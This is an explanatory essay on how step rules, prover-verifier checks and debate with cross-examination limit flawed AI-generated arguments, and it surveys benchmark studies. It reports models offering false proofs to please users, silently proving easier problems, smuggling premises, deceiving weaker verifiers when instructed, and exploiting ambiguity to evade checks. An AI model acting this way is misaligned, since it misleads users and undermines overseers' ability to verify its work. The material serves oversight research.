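# How rules on the steps of AI-generated arguments limit persuasive but flawed reasoning

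## What does it mean to restrict the steps of an argument?

An argument is a series of statements that leads from premises to a conclusion. People have long set rules for how arguments may proceed. A geometry textbook lets a proof start only from its axioms, and a court gives the other side a chance to question a witness. Such rules have a new use in artificial intelligence (AI), because large language models, the programs behind chatbots, now write arguments that their readers could not have written. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives long derivations and audits of long schedules as examples. Readers may still be able to check such an argument, and how well they can do so depends partly on what the model was allowed to include.

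The vocabulary comes from the theory of computation. The prover produces the argument, and the verifier reads it and accepts or rejects it. Either can be a person or a program. A step is a single move from stated premises to a new claim. A step rule is a condition that a step must meet to be accepted, such as naming the premises it uses. Free prose has no step rules. The strictest rules are those of a proof assistant, software that checks every inference in a proof written in a formal language.

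Goldreich (2008), in the primer *Probabilistic Proof Systems*, first describes a traditional mathematical proof as a fixed sequence of statements, each either self-evident or derived from earlier ones by self-evident rules. Goldreich then replaces "self-evident" with "commonly agreed upon", which is more useful here because step rules are an agreement between prover and verifier about which steps will count. This agreement is useful only because the verifier does not trust the prover and therefore needs a proof.

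### A false proof and a rule that stops it

A well-known argument in school algebra starts with two equal, nonzero numbers and ends with 2 = 1. The last column replaces both letters with 1.

| Line | Equation | How it follows | With a = b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a = b | premise | 1 = 1 |
| 2 | a² = ab | multiply both sides by a | 1 = 1 |
| 3 | a² − b² = ab − b² | subtract b² from both sides | 0 = 0 |
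| 4 | (a − b)(a + b) = b(a − b) | factor both sides | 0 = 0 |
| 5 | a + b = b | cancel a − b | 2 = 1 |
| 6 | 2b = b | write b for a, since a = b | 2 = 1 |
| 7 | 2 = 1 | cancel b | 2 = 1 |

Every line through line 4 is true. The next step cancels a − b, which means dividing both sides by zero, because a and b are equal. Line 4 amounts to "zero times two equals one times zero", and we can't conclude anything about two and one from that. The step would fool nobody if it were written with numerals, but the letters hide the zero, and most readers have cancelled factors so often without harm that they no longer check whether the factor is zero.

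A step rule could require the prover to show that any factor it cancels is not zero. The prover can do this at line 7, because the premises include that b is not zero. At line 5, it would have to show that a − b is not zero, which means that a and b differ. But line 1 is the premise that they are equal, so the proof cannot get past line 5. The verifier can stop it without any special insight, by noticing that a factor was cancelled and looking for the line that shows the factor is not zero.

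The rule does not exclude other false proofs. The squares of 4 − 9/2 and 5 − 9/2 are both 1/4. Setting them equal, taking the square root of each side and adding 9/2 gives 4 = 5. This proof cancels no factor. Its mistake is to assume that numbers with equal squares are equal, when they may differ in sign, so excluding it requires another rule. A prover can always come up with a bad move that nobody has thought to forbid, which is a reason to prefer a list of permitted moves to a list of forbidden ones.

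### Soundness and completeness

Goldreich defines soundness to mean that nothing a prover does can trick the verifier into accepting a false statement. Completeness means that for every true statement in some range chosen beforehand, some prover can get the verifier to accept it. Each is trivial to achieve without the other, because a verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

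Soundness may also allow a small, stated probability of error. In a story from the primer, Athena says that nectar from the new jars tastes worse than nectar from the old ones. Zeus has a hundred glasses poured, each from a jar picked at random, and asks her to say whether each came from a new or an old jar. If she could not taste the difference, she would get all hundred right with probability 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. The formal definition requires only that the verifier reject a false statement at least half the time in a single round. Repeating the round k times reduces the chance of error to at most 1 in 2ᵏ.

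For trained models, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) requires soundness for every possible text that ends in a wrong answer, but completeness only for the texts that one particular prover actually writes. This difference seems right, since a verifier has to withstand any argument but only needs to recognise good ones in a single style.

Their definitions cover only the final answer, however, and an answer can be right by luck. Striking out the two sixes in 16/64 leaves 1/4, which is correct, but striking out the two threes in 13/39 leaves 1/9, when the true value is 1/3. A verifier who passes the first calculation has accepted a true conclusion but a worthless argument, and the same method can lead to a false conclusion the next time someone uses it. The term "false acceptance" therefore covers accepting either an unsound argument or a false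 conclusion.

### Allowed arguments and accepted arguments

Let R be a set of step rules and A(R) the set of all arguments that obey them. Let F(R) be the set of arguments in A(R) that the verifier accepts even though their conclusions are false. If F(R) is empty, the system is sound with no probability of error; otherwise, the rules leave the prover some freedom to mislead.

Adding a rule can shrink A(R) but never enlarge it, because an argument that obeys the longer list of rules also obeys the shorter one. This holds even for rules that require extra text. A proof that includes the remark "b is not zero" was already permissible before the cancelling rule was added, and the rule only removes the proofs that lack such a remark. As long as the verifier judges each remaining argument as before, F(R) cannot grow either.

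The rule that a divisor must be shown to be nonzero also rejects some sound arguments. Someone who goes from 3x = 12 to x = 4 without saying that 3 is not zero has reasoned correctly but broken the rule. Adding one short line fixes this, which is only a little tedious. A complete ban on cancelling would stop the false proof just as well, but it would do far more harm because it might leave some true conclusions with no permitted argument. Completeness suffers only when true conclusions are lost in this way. Some of this loss is unavoidable in rich enough subjects. Goldreich points to the theorems of Gödel and Turing, which make precise the fact that not every set of truths has a reasonable proof system that proves all of them and no falsehoods.

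The condition that the verifier judges "as before" may not hold, because real readers react to form. Numbered lines with a reason beside each may help them find a gap in the argument, or may give the impression that somebody has already checked it. In the second case, a stricter rule could increase the number of false acceptances, and the set picture doesn't rule this out. Only trials with actual verifiers can settle which effect occurs.

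### Where the freedom sits

If the rules still leave the AI some freedom, that freedom can come from the meaning of the words, what a single step may do, how much of the argument the verifier checks, or the choice of which true things to mention.

The word "cancel" is an example of freedom in meaning. In school algebra, it can mean subtracting the same term from both sides of an equation, which is always safe, or dividing both sides by the same factor, which is not always safe. A prover who defends line 5 with "what is equal on both sides cancels" makes a claim that is true in the first sense but uses it in the second. Logicians call this equivocation, which means using one expression in two senses so that each step looks right under a different one.

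A rule about cancelling also has no effect if the prover can skip writing the cancellation down. For example, "Since a = b, clearly a + b = b" goes straight from line 1 to line 5 without showing a cancelled factor, so the rule never applies. The allowed size of a step therefore matters as much as the allowed kinds of step.

Some of an argument may go unread. Zhang and colleagues consider an organiser who must decide whether a conference schedule written by a language model is free of conflicts. The claim breaks down into a list of requirements, such as that two sessions with the same speaker do not overlap. The organiser draws one requirement at random and checks it against the records, rejecting the schedule if the requirement fails and drawing again if it holds. With J requirements, a faulty schedule fails each draw with probability at least 1/J, whatever the model replies.

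If a schedule breaks one of twenty requirements and the organiser gets 99 checks in 100 right, their formulas require about sixty random draws to bring the guaranteed bound on accepting it below 5 per cent. Over the same sixty draws, a schedule that meets every requirement has only about a 55 per cent chance of passing, if every slip by the organiser counts as a failed check. Checking each requirement once would take less work and make the organiser less likely to accept the bad schedule or reject the good one. Random checks save work when a false claim has to break many requirements, and a rule about format can sometimes ensure that it does. For example, Goldreich describes probabilistically checkable proofs, which spread a proof out redundantly so that a verifier who reads a few random places will probably find an error if the claim is false.

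The example also shows that a longer review is not always better, since each added check gives a true claim another chance to fail. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) had earlier given formulas in which both kinds of error shrink as the number of rounds increases. There, a true claim is rejected only if the verifier is still raising challenges when the rounds run out, whereas in the schedule review a single failed check is enough.

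Finally, a prover can mislead by making only true statements. It might correctly report that every speaker is available and every room is free, but omit that two overlapping sessions share a speaker. The organiser then wrongly concludes that the schedule works. Because the argument itself states no false conclusion, it is not a member of F(R). Remaining freedom is therefore broader than F(R). It includes every choice the rules leave to the prover that could lead the verifier to believe something false.

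### Who is looking for the gap

Suppose that one draft in ten thousand contains a flaw that the verifier would miss and that supports a false conclusion. A prover that writes one draft and submits it will rarely mislead the verifier. But a prover that writes fifty thousand independent drafts, and can test each on a copy of the verifier, has a better than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one that works. The set F(R) is the same in both cases, but its size matters less than whether the prover can find a member.

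When a prover makes mistakes without looking for a weakness in the verifier, some of them will be obvious. Because the mistakes aren't chosen to escape detection, the share that the verifier catches in a fair sample is a decent guide to the share it will catch later.

If a developer keeps whichever argument the verifier scores highest, or trains a model on the verifier's approval, the flaws that survive are the ones the verifier misses, even if nobody intends this. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) tested the simplest version of this with computer programs. A small language model wrote many candidate solutions to each programming problem, and the same model judged them without running them. The researchers then ran the real tests. The judge's choices achieved 0.835 of the quality that selection by the tests would have achieved when it picked from two candidates, and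 0.729 when it picked from thirty-two. This drop occurred without anyone telling the model to cheat, though the study is small, it tested programs rather than arguments, and a stronger judge showed no significant drop. When the researchers did tell the model to write subtly wrong code, most of its code was still correct, so that part of the experiment reveals little about deliberate deception.

A prover that intends to deceive chooses its argument to produce a false belief. It can put the flaw where the verifier is least able to detect it and adapt its answers to the verifier's questions. Kim and Lee train what they call a "sneaky" model for something close to this role. They give it the correct answer so that it can avoid it, and reward it for convincing a verifier of a wrong one. Whether such a model intends anything is open to dispute, but the verifier faces the same problem either way.

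The definition of soundness treats all these provers alike, since it covers anything a prover might do. Weaker guarantees hold only for some provers. Goldreich describes systems with computational soundness, where the verifier is safe only if a cheating prover's computing power stays within a certain limit. When both prover and verifier are language models, even this guarantee is usually missing. Sedoc and colleagues concede that the formal guarantees do not carry over to this case, because the verifying model may overlook a flaw or reject a good argument, so they instead measure how often accepted answers are right. This measurement is useful, but it applies only to the kind of prover tested. An error rate based on honest mistakes sets no upper limit on how often a prover could succeed by searching for flaws the verifier will miss.

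## How often do flawed arguments pass when any step is allowed?

Language models write most of their arguments in free prose. Such an argument can mislead someone only if a prover writes it and a verifier accepts it. Researchers have mostly measured these two events separately, and mostly in mathematics, where experts can usually settle whether a proof is sound.

### How often models offer proofs of false statements

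Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, collected more than 600 problems from 2025 mathematics competitions and used a language model to turn each into a false but plausible statement. For example, one problem was to prove that a polynomial meeting a given condition has a nonreal root, and the altered version was to prove that it has none. A medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad then polished the statements and removed those that were meaningless or too obviously false, which left 501.

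Of the eleven models tested, GPT-5 did best, but it still offered a proof of the false statement 28.5 per cent of the time, compared with 70.1 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1. On problems that call for a full proof, GPT-5's rate was 38.4 per cent. Its rate on these problems was 20.8 per cent when it could prove the original theorem and 47.2 per cent when it could not.

Petrov and colleagues call this behaviour sycophancy, meaning that the model goes along with whatever the user seems to believe. When they asked a small model, Qwen3-4B, to prove the opposite of each false statement, it tried to do so in 97.7 per cent of cases. This shows that which side the model argues depends largely on how the request is worded, though I don't think it shows that the model knew which side was true. Telling models to check the statement before proving it greatly reduced sycophancy in some cases, with DeepSeek-V3.1's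 rate falling by 34.4 percentage points.

The best models have improved a lot since then. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) run BrokenArXiv, a research-level version of the test that they refresh every month. Its false statements come from conjectures and predictions that recent papers have refuted. In the August 2026 edition, GPT-6 Astra did not claim a proof in any of its 168 responses. In 77 it labeled the statement false, and in the other 91 it reported that it could not find a proof.

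Other current models do worse. Each response is scored out of three points, with none for a claimed proof, two for admitting failure, and three for pointing out that the statement is false. A model that always admitted failure would score 66.7 per cent, and no open model beats that. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which is not open, scored 39.8 per cent in October. A score that low means that at least two-fifths of its responses earned one point or none. Those responses claimed to prove the false statement, changed it without saying so, or "repaired" it into something that was still false.

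This test measures how often a model produces a false proof when asked to attempt a proof. Even a perfect score would not show how convincing a false proof the model could write if someone wanted one.

### Where the flaw hides

Competition problems are short, and their flaws are often easy to find once someone has the official solution. Research-level proofs give a prover more places to go wrong. The First Proof project tested models on ten questions that had come up in mathematicians' own unpublished work, and the mathematicians wrote reports on what the models got wrong. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, sorted these failures into four kinds:

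- **Fabricated citation:** the model relies on a paper or lemma that does not exist.
- **Smuggled premise:** the model asserts something substantial with no proof or source, usually as if it were common knowledge.
- **Silent reformulation:** the model solves an easier problem and presents the result as a solution to the original.
- **Compatibility gap:** each local part of the proof works, but the model never checks that the parts fit together.

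The clearest example of the smuggled premise comes from a question about whether two probability measures from mathematical physics are equivalent, meaning that they agree on which events have probability zero. They are not. The model began by asserting that one of them is equivalent to a simpler, well-understood measure, and called this "a fundamental result in constructive field theory". That claim is false in three dimensions, the case the question is about. Everything after it follows correctly, so a reader who checks only whether each line follows from the previous ones will find nothing wrong.

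Banerjee and Bhattacharjee also generated eight proofs of their own with Gemini 2.5 Flash. None reached a correct result, and all eight contained a smuggled premise. They could not confirm that any of the 22 citations was fabricated, but six remained unresolved. I would not treat eight out of eight as a general rate, because the sample is tiny, the model was far from the strongest available, and the three questions were chosen because they had shown fabricated citations or smuggled premises.

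To detect the problem automatically, they searched for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument", then asked a model whether the claim beside each phrase needed support. All five claims the model flagged were real smuggled premises, but they came from only four of the eight proofs. In the other four, the prover had used no such phrase. It had typically applied a real theorem or a familiar manipulation where the conditions for using it did not hold, so a reader has to know those conditions to notice the error.

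In *QED*, An, Ye and colleagues (2026) report seeing silent reformulation in their own work with newer models, where a model might restrict the domain or prove a special case, then present the result as the theorem it was asked for. The proof may be entirely correct, so a verifier that checks it carefully but only skims the statement will accept it.

In the first round of the First Proof math test, the models failed on nearly every question. In the second round, the best model got six or seven of ten questions basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, but a reader would still have to catch the errors in the other three or four.

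### How often model graders accept flawed proofs

Because expert time is scarce, developers often use one language model to grade another's proofs. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works. Five models wrote proofs for 272 university-level problems, and 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours marking them from 0 to 1. Seven models then marked the same proofs, using an expert-refined rubric for each problem. A mark of 0.9 or higher counted as a pass.

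The experts passed 67.7 per cent of the proofs. The table applies the published rates for three of the graders to 1,000 proofs, of which the experts would pass 677 and fail 323. "Flawed" proofs are those the experts failed, including incomplete proofs of true statements.

| Grader | Proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed | Sound proofs failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 722 | 128 | 83 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 741 | 123 | 59 |
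| Llama 4 Maverick | 902 | 242 | 17 |

DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate was closest to the experts', but only because the flawed proofs it accepted partly offset the valid proofs it rejected. GPT-5.2 Pro passed more proofs than DeepSeek-V3 but made fewer errors of both kinds. It still accepted 38 per cent of the flawed proofs, and about one in six of the proofs it passed was flawed.

One problem in abstract algebra had a false statement, which the provers "proved" by inventing algebraic facts, such as that polynomials in two variables, x and y, form a principal ideal domain. In a principal ideal domain, every ideal (a set closed under addition and under multiplication by anything in the ring) consists of the multiples of a single element. The polynomials with no constant term are a counterexample. A single element that generated them would have to divide both x and y, so it would be a nonzero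 constant, but the multiples of a nonzero constant include every polynomial. The experts gave these proofs zero, but nearly every model grader gave them 0.9, and GPT-5.2 Pro called one "mathematically sound and well-structured".

The graders could also penalise a correct answer. One problem asked for a proof of an "if and only if" statement that was true in only one direction. When a prover gave a valid counterexample to the other direction, DeepSeek-V3 graded the counterexample as correct but marked the answer down to 0.75 for not proving what the problem asked.

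Some graders seem to have rewarded appearance. Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick tended to give higher marks to proofs with denser mathematical notation, though the correlations were weak (about 0.16). GPT-5.2 Pro showed no such tendency, but it gave marks of 0.25 and 0.5 to submissions that contained only the problem and an error message, explaining that they included the correct problem statement. The graders wrote these explanations after choosing a mark, so the explanations may not reflect how they chose it. Gonzalez and colleagues also looked at runs in which graders could write an analysis, and there too the graders often identified a serious flaw but passed the proof anyway.

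Stricter instructions mostly reduced one kind of error while increasing another. With a rubric that penalised using advanced theorems without deriving them, DeepSeek-V3's acceptance of flawed proofs fell from 39.6 to 35.1 per cent, but its rejection of sound ones rose from 12.3 to 16.1 per cent. Some of those extra rejections may be correct under the new rubric, because the experts had marked the proofs under the more permissive one. Llama 4 Maverick's results barely changed.

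*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses deliberately planted errors, because accidental ones vary in ways nobody controls. The researchers started with correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserted subtle errors, each meant to lower the grade by a certain number of points under an official-style marking scheme. The resulting 48 solutions, with grades from 0 to 7, are part of a benchmark called Trojan-Bench.

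The study measured agreement with the quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 when two graders always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict. It penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so a four-point gap counts sixteen times as much as a one-point gap. Two experts reached 0.76 with each other. Of the study's 20 models, 14 were compared on these 48 solutions, and none reached 0.70 even when given a reference solution and the marking scheme. Without them, the best model reached 0.53. This second test is closer to the situation of someone reading a new argument, for which no reference solution exists.

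Asking a model repeatedly did not help much. When Ospanov and colleagues took the most common of sixteen grades from Gemini 3 Pro, its agreement with the experts stayed at 0.45, and it still gave about 1.4 points too many on average. Repetition removes random slips but not mistakes the model makes every time. Gemini's agreement rose to 0.63 when it wrote a defence of every possible grade and then judged which defence was fairest. However, this method needs a reference solution, and it made almost no difference for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

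These graders are older than the best models of late 2026, so the exact rates are probably out of date. But newer graders will also have to check arguments from newer provers, whose remaining mistakes are likely to be harder to find.

### A prover told to defend the wrong answer

The proofs in these studies either came from models trying to solve the problem or had errors planted by researchers. Zhang and colleagues tested a prover instructed to deceive, using questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. They gave the prover, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the correct answer and told it to argue for a wrong one. The verifier, a smaller model called Claude Haiku 4.5, did not know about this instruction and could challenge the prover for up to twelve rounds.

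The verifier accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs, or 6.1 per cent. In a second version, the researchers also told the prover that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed the prover to keep up a convincing defence. This time the verifier accepted 18 wrong answers, or 9.1 per cent, but the difference could easily be chance.

These rates are lower than the rate at which the same verifier accepted the prover's honest mistakes. When the prover was answering honestly, it got 47 of the questions wrong at first, and the verifier accepted seven of those answers unchanged, or 14.9 per cent. The likely reason for the difference is that the deceptive prover had to defend a wrong answer to every question, including those Haiku could answer itself, while the honest mistakes fell on questions that were hard even for the stronger model.

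Results on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of questions, support this explanation. The same verifier accepted 134 of 417 wrong initial answers (32.1 per cent) and only 24 of 96 right ones (25 per cent), so its approval was no evidence that an answer was correct. Acceptance rates also depend on the choice of models. With GPT-5.5 as the prover and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the verifier, the verifier accepted 36.9 per cent of wrong answers and 73.5 per cent of right ones.

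Zhang and colleagues say that the rates of 6 and 9 per cent cover only two sets of instructions to the prover, so they do not estimate what an arbitrary prover could achieve. I would add that each run was a single attempt. The prover could not test arguments on a copy of the verifier and submit only the best one, and it could not choose which questions to lie about. A deceptive prover that could choose would presumably not lie about the easy ones.

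### What repeated attempts do to a small error rate

If a verifier accepts 1 per cent of flawed arguments and a prover makes k independent attempts to pass one, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99ᵏ. This reaches 50 per cent at 69 attempts and about 87 per cent at 200. To keep it below 5 per cent over 200 attempts, the verifier could accept only about one flawed argument in 3,900. At the 9.1 per cent rate from the deception test, at least one of ten independent attempts would pass about 61 per cent of the time.

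Real attempts are rarely independent. At the other extreme, a verifier might accept every flawed argument for 1 per cent of claims and reject every flawed argument for the rest. A prover that had to defend one assigned claim would then gain nothing from trying 200 times. But a prover that could choose from a long list of claims would find one that the verifier wrongly accepts as quickly as it would with independent attempts. Most cases probably lie between these extremes.

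Selection can also leave mostly flawed proofs when nobody is trying to deceive. If a problem is so hard that only one attempt in 200 is sound, and a verifier accepts every sound proof and 1 per cent of flawed ones, then 200 attempts will yield, on average, one sound proof and about two flawed proofs that pass. About two-thirds of the accepted proofs are then wrong.

A careful system can accept far fewer flawed proofs. An and colleagues built an open-source system, also called QED, in which some models write proofs of open research problems and others check them. In one configuration, GPT-5.5 filled both roles. It produced 214 candidate proofs and accepted 17, all of which experts upheld. If most of the 197 rejected candidates were flawed, a grader with GPT-5.2 Pro's 38 per cent false-acceptance rate would have accepted around 75 of them. The improvement may come from the newer model or from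 the checking procedure, which covers the problem statement, the citations and each step in turn.

This result comes from a small sample. Even if the 17 cases were independent, finding no errors would be compatible with a true error rate among accepted proofs of up to about 16 per cent. The provers saw the verifier's reports between rounds, so they could learn something about what it would accept, but their task was to repair the flaws rather than hide them.

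Generating several responses may help little if a weaker judge chooses among them. Petrov and colleagues had Qwen3-235B write four responses to each false statement and pick the best one itself. Its rate of false proofs fell by only 8.4 percentage points, from 64.9 per cent. The rate would have been far lower if the model had picked a truthful response whenever one was available, but it often chose a false proof over a response that pointed out the error.

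### Human readers

People often make the final judgement, and a polished but flawed argument can mislead them too. The best-known evidence, now mostly of historical interest, comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen and colleagues, 2024). The study examined reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people are likely to approve of. People had a few minutes to judge each answer, either to a question about a long text or to a programming task. Training made them more likely to approve the answers but did not make the models better at the tasks. Although nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone, the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 per cent for the reading questions and 18.3 per cent for the programs.

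Explanations can have a similar effect without any special training. Zhang and colleagues cite a fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues (2024) in which a language model's explanations helped people work more efficiently but also led them to accept convincing wrong answers.

GPT-6 Astra's record on BrokenArXiv has since shown that a highly trained model can admit when it has no proof, but models have also become more persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The study measured persuasion rather than the detection of flaws, so it does not give a false-acceptance rate. Its results do suggest that feeling convinced by an argument is a poor substitute for checking it.

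### What a measurement has to report

The false-acceptance rate is the number of flawed arguments a verifier accepts, divided by the number of flawed arguments it receives. It is easy to confuse with the share of accepted arguments that are flawed, which a user needs to know when deciding whether to trust an accepted proof. That share also depends on how many flawed arguments the verifier receives. QED's zero out of 17 is a share of accepted arguments, so it might not hold for a prover that produced sound proofs less often.

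A study also has to report false rejections, the share of sound arguments that the verifier rejects. An and colleagues do not say how many of the 197 rejected candidates were sound, so we can't tell how much of the verifier's clean record came from detecting flaws and how much from rejecting arguments too readily. Agreement scores such as the kappa have a different weakness, because they combine false acceptances and false rejections in one number.

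Finally, a study has to report how hard the prover searched, including the number of attempts per claim, whether the prover had access to the verifier's decisions or a copy of the verifier, whether its developers had trained it on those decisions, and who chose the claims. I think the most useful result would be a curve showing the chance of at least one false acceptance as the number of attempts grows, with the false-rejection rate beside it. None of these studies of proofs provides one. The closest is Reddy M and Karmakar's comparison of choosing among two computer programs with choosing among thirty-two.

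## How does ambiguity hide an unsound step, and does cross-examination expose it?

In most of these studies, the verifier had to find the flaw without help. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed adding a second prover that gains by pointing it out. Two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human verifier decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. In their example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The verifier only has to follow one line of objections and replies until one side gives up, rather than compare everything about the two places. Developers would train the systems by having them play this game against each other.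 Irving and colleagues hope that honesty becomes the winning strategy because "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", but they say that only experiments can show whether this holds in a given setting.

### Evasion in free text

A team at OpenAI ran such experiments in the second half of 2019, with people playing the AI systems. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates in which one prover honestly defended the right answer to a physics question and the other defended a worse one. The questions came from the book *Thinking Physics* and needed little calculation but were easy to get wrong. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The team wanted verifiers to choose the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time, after at most ten minutes with the debate. It set the target this high because a small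 statistical edge would not show that honesty had the clear, systematic advantage the team wanted.

At first the provers wrote free-text statements of up to 350 characters. The team showed the transcripts to online crowd workers, who tended to rush. It then switched to capable, motivated verifiers who could question the provers, but the debates still didn't work reliably, even when a verifier spent about an hour on one.

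Evasion caused much of the trouble. In one debate, the honest prover asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied from place to place. The dishonest prover understood the question but asked what "the density varying" meant, then changed the subject with another question. Verifiers lost track of which objections the provers had answered. Many debates turned into two people repeating the most appealing parts of their case.

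The team responded with step rules:

1. Each prover supports its position with two to four claims. The position and the claims together may take up at most 250 characters.
2. Each prover objects to parts of the other's argument, again in at most 250 characters.
3. Each prover concedes or challenges every objection it receives.
4. The next round is only about one of the challenged objections.
5. When the rounds run out, or no challenged objection is left, the verifier decides the last dispute, and whoever wins it wins the whole debate.

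These rules are based on the fact that an argument for a false conclusion must contain a false claim or a bad inference somewhere. If the honest prover can keep steering the debate towards that flaw, the last dispute will be small enough for a non-expert to judge. To be cautious, the team let the dishonest prover choose which challenged objection came next.

The rules made evasion harder but exposed another problem. When the honest prover tried to pin down a claim, the dishonest prover could often choose whichever interpretation suited it at that point.

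### One claim with two readings

Suppose the dishonest prover wants the verifier to accept a false conclusion, Y. It argues that X is true and that X implies Y. But X has two readings, X₁ and X₂.

| Reading | Is it true? | Does it imply Y? |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | yes | no |
| X₂ | no | yes |

A sound argument needs a single reading of X that is true and implies Y. Here, X₁ is true but doesn't imply Y, and X₂ implies Y but is false. The rules let the dishonest prover switch between them, so it can say it meant X₁ when its opponent disputes X, and X₂ when its opponent disputes the inference to Y. Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

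Recursion makes this trick easier, even though it was supposed to expose flaws. The verifier mostly judges the last dispute, so they no longer see the other half of the argument, where the word has to mean something else.

For example, there are four primes up to 10 (2, 3, 5 and 7). A dishonest prover says there are five, because there are three up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. If "between" includes 5, there are two primes in that range (5 and 7), but the prover has counted 5 twice. The second count is wrong if "between" excludes 5, because 7 is then the only prime in the range.

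In the physics debates, the two readings were harder to tell apart. One dishonest prover argued about an iceberg floating in a tub of water with an air bubble inside it. It claimed that the iceberg sits lower once the air has escaped, that "its displacement increases", and that water therefore spills over the edge of the tub. To see the error, suppose the iceberg weighs 900 kilograms and has a 100-litre bubble entirely below the waterline. A floating object pushes aside its own weight of water, here 900 litres if we ignore the weight of the air. When the air escapes and water fills the hole, the ice has to push aside all 900 litres by itself, so it sinks until another 100 litres of ice are under water.

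| Volume below the waterline | Before the air escapes | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ice | 800 litres | 900 litres |
| Air | 100 litres | 0 litres |
| Ice and air together | 900 litres | 900 litres |

If "its displacement" refers to the ice alone, it increases from 800 to 900 litres, but this doesn't make the water spill over because the total for the ice and air is unchanged. If the phrase refers to the ice and air together, an increase would make the water spill over, but there is no increase. The dishonest prover used the ice-only reading to defend the claim that the displacement increases, and the combined reading to defend the claim that the water spills over.

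The honest prover could try to explain to the verifier that its opponent is now defending an increase in one quantity but earlier needed an increase in another. Barnes and colleagues found that such explanations sometimes worked but were not reliable, because they are hard to follow and must fit into very little text.

### Why the verifier can't simply demand clarity

A rule that anyone who makes an ambiguous claim loses would also penalize honest provers, who make ambiguous claims too. For example, "the displacement due to the iceberg" has many reasonable readings. It might include or exclude the air bubble, and it might refer to the ice that takes up space under water or to the water that the iceberg's weight pushes aside. "Weight" is ambiguous as well, because the surrounding air holds the iceberg up very slightly, so the force it exerts downwards is a little less than its mass times gravity.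 No one can settle all of this in 250 characters. Splitting an argument into small pieces also removes the context that would normally show a reader which meaning applies.

If there are only two readings, the honest prover can ask which one its opponent means before deciding what to attack. This stops working when a concept is too large to specify in the text available. For example, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways to color a grid of 100 by 100 squares if each square is black or white. With an alphabet of 100 symbols, there are fewer than 2¹⁶⁶² texts of up to 250 characters, so at least one text would have to stand for more than 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ grids. Even after the prover asks for a few more details, an enormous number of grids would remain possible.

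Barnes and colleagues make the same point with a long computation whose states are too large for the verifier to read. The dishonest prover gives the starting state, a false final state and a vague description of the state halfway through. The honest prover has to say which half contains the error. In the first round of their simplified case, exactly one midpoint follows from the start and exactly one leads to the false end, so the honest prover only needs to ask about one bit on which these midpoints differ. But after two rounds, the disputed stretch begins and ends with vaguely described states. The dishonest prover can then fill in the midpoint to fit whichever half the honest prover does not challenge, and no manageable number of questions rules this out.

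### Questioning an earlier copy

The team's solution was cross-examination. Whenever a prover makes a statement, the system saves a copy of the prover at that moment. The opponent can later ask this copy what the statement meant, with the question and the reply each limited to 200 characters. The copy has no record of the later debate, so it can't choose the meaning that helps with the current dispute. The questioning takes place outside the main debate and takes up the verifier's time only if someone quotes it.

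In the iceberg debate, the honest prover asks a copy whether "the iceberg's displacement" means the volume of ice and air below the waterline or only the volume of ice. The reply tells it what to attack:

- **Only the ice:** it disputes the step to the water spilling over, which needs an increase in the total.
- **Ice and air:** it disputes the claim that the displacement increases, because the air doesn't sink lower but escapes.
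- **Neither, or no clear answer:** it rephrases the question to meet any fair complaint, and if the evasion continues, it quotes the replies to the verifier.

Cross-examination is least certain to work in the last case, where a copy refuses to say whether a claim is true. Barnes and colleagues argue that a prover has to say something specific to support its conclusion, so a copy that refuses shouldn't be able to rely on that claim later. They accept that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the method.

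A dishonest prover might try to avoid commitment by answering at random. The rules let the opponent put the same question to several copies of the prover, perhaps ten, and choose which answer to quote. If each copy picks one of two readings by coin toss, the chance that all ten agree is only 1 in 512. The same rule can also hurt an honest prover. If it misspeaks once in a hundred answers, it has about a 10 per cent chance of doing so at least once in ten, and its opponent could present the slip as a contradiction. Showing the verifier all ten answers would help. A commenter on the post pointed out that an opponent could also ask something so obscure that two honest copies might well give different answers.

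Cross-examination also works when states are too large to write down. The honest prover can ask a copy of the dishonest prover from the start of the debate about single bits of the computation, such as the 40th bit of the halfway state. If the copies answer consistently, this has the same effect as the dishonest prover writing out every state in advance, and the honest prover can narrow the error down to a single step. That step involves few enough bits for the verifier to read. If the dishonest prover then changes its answer about one of those bits, it contradicts the earlier copy.

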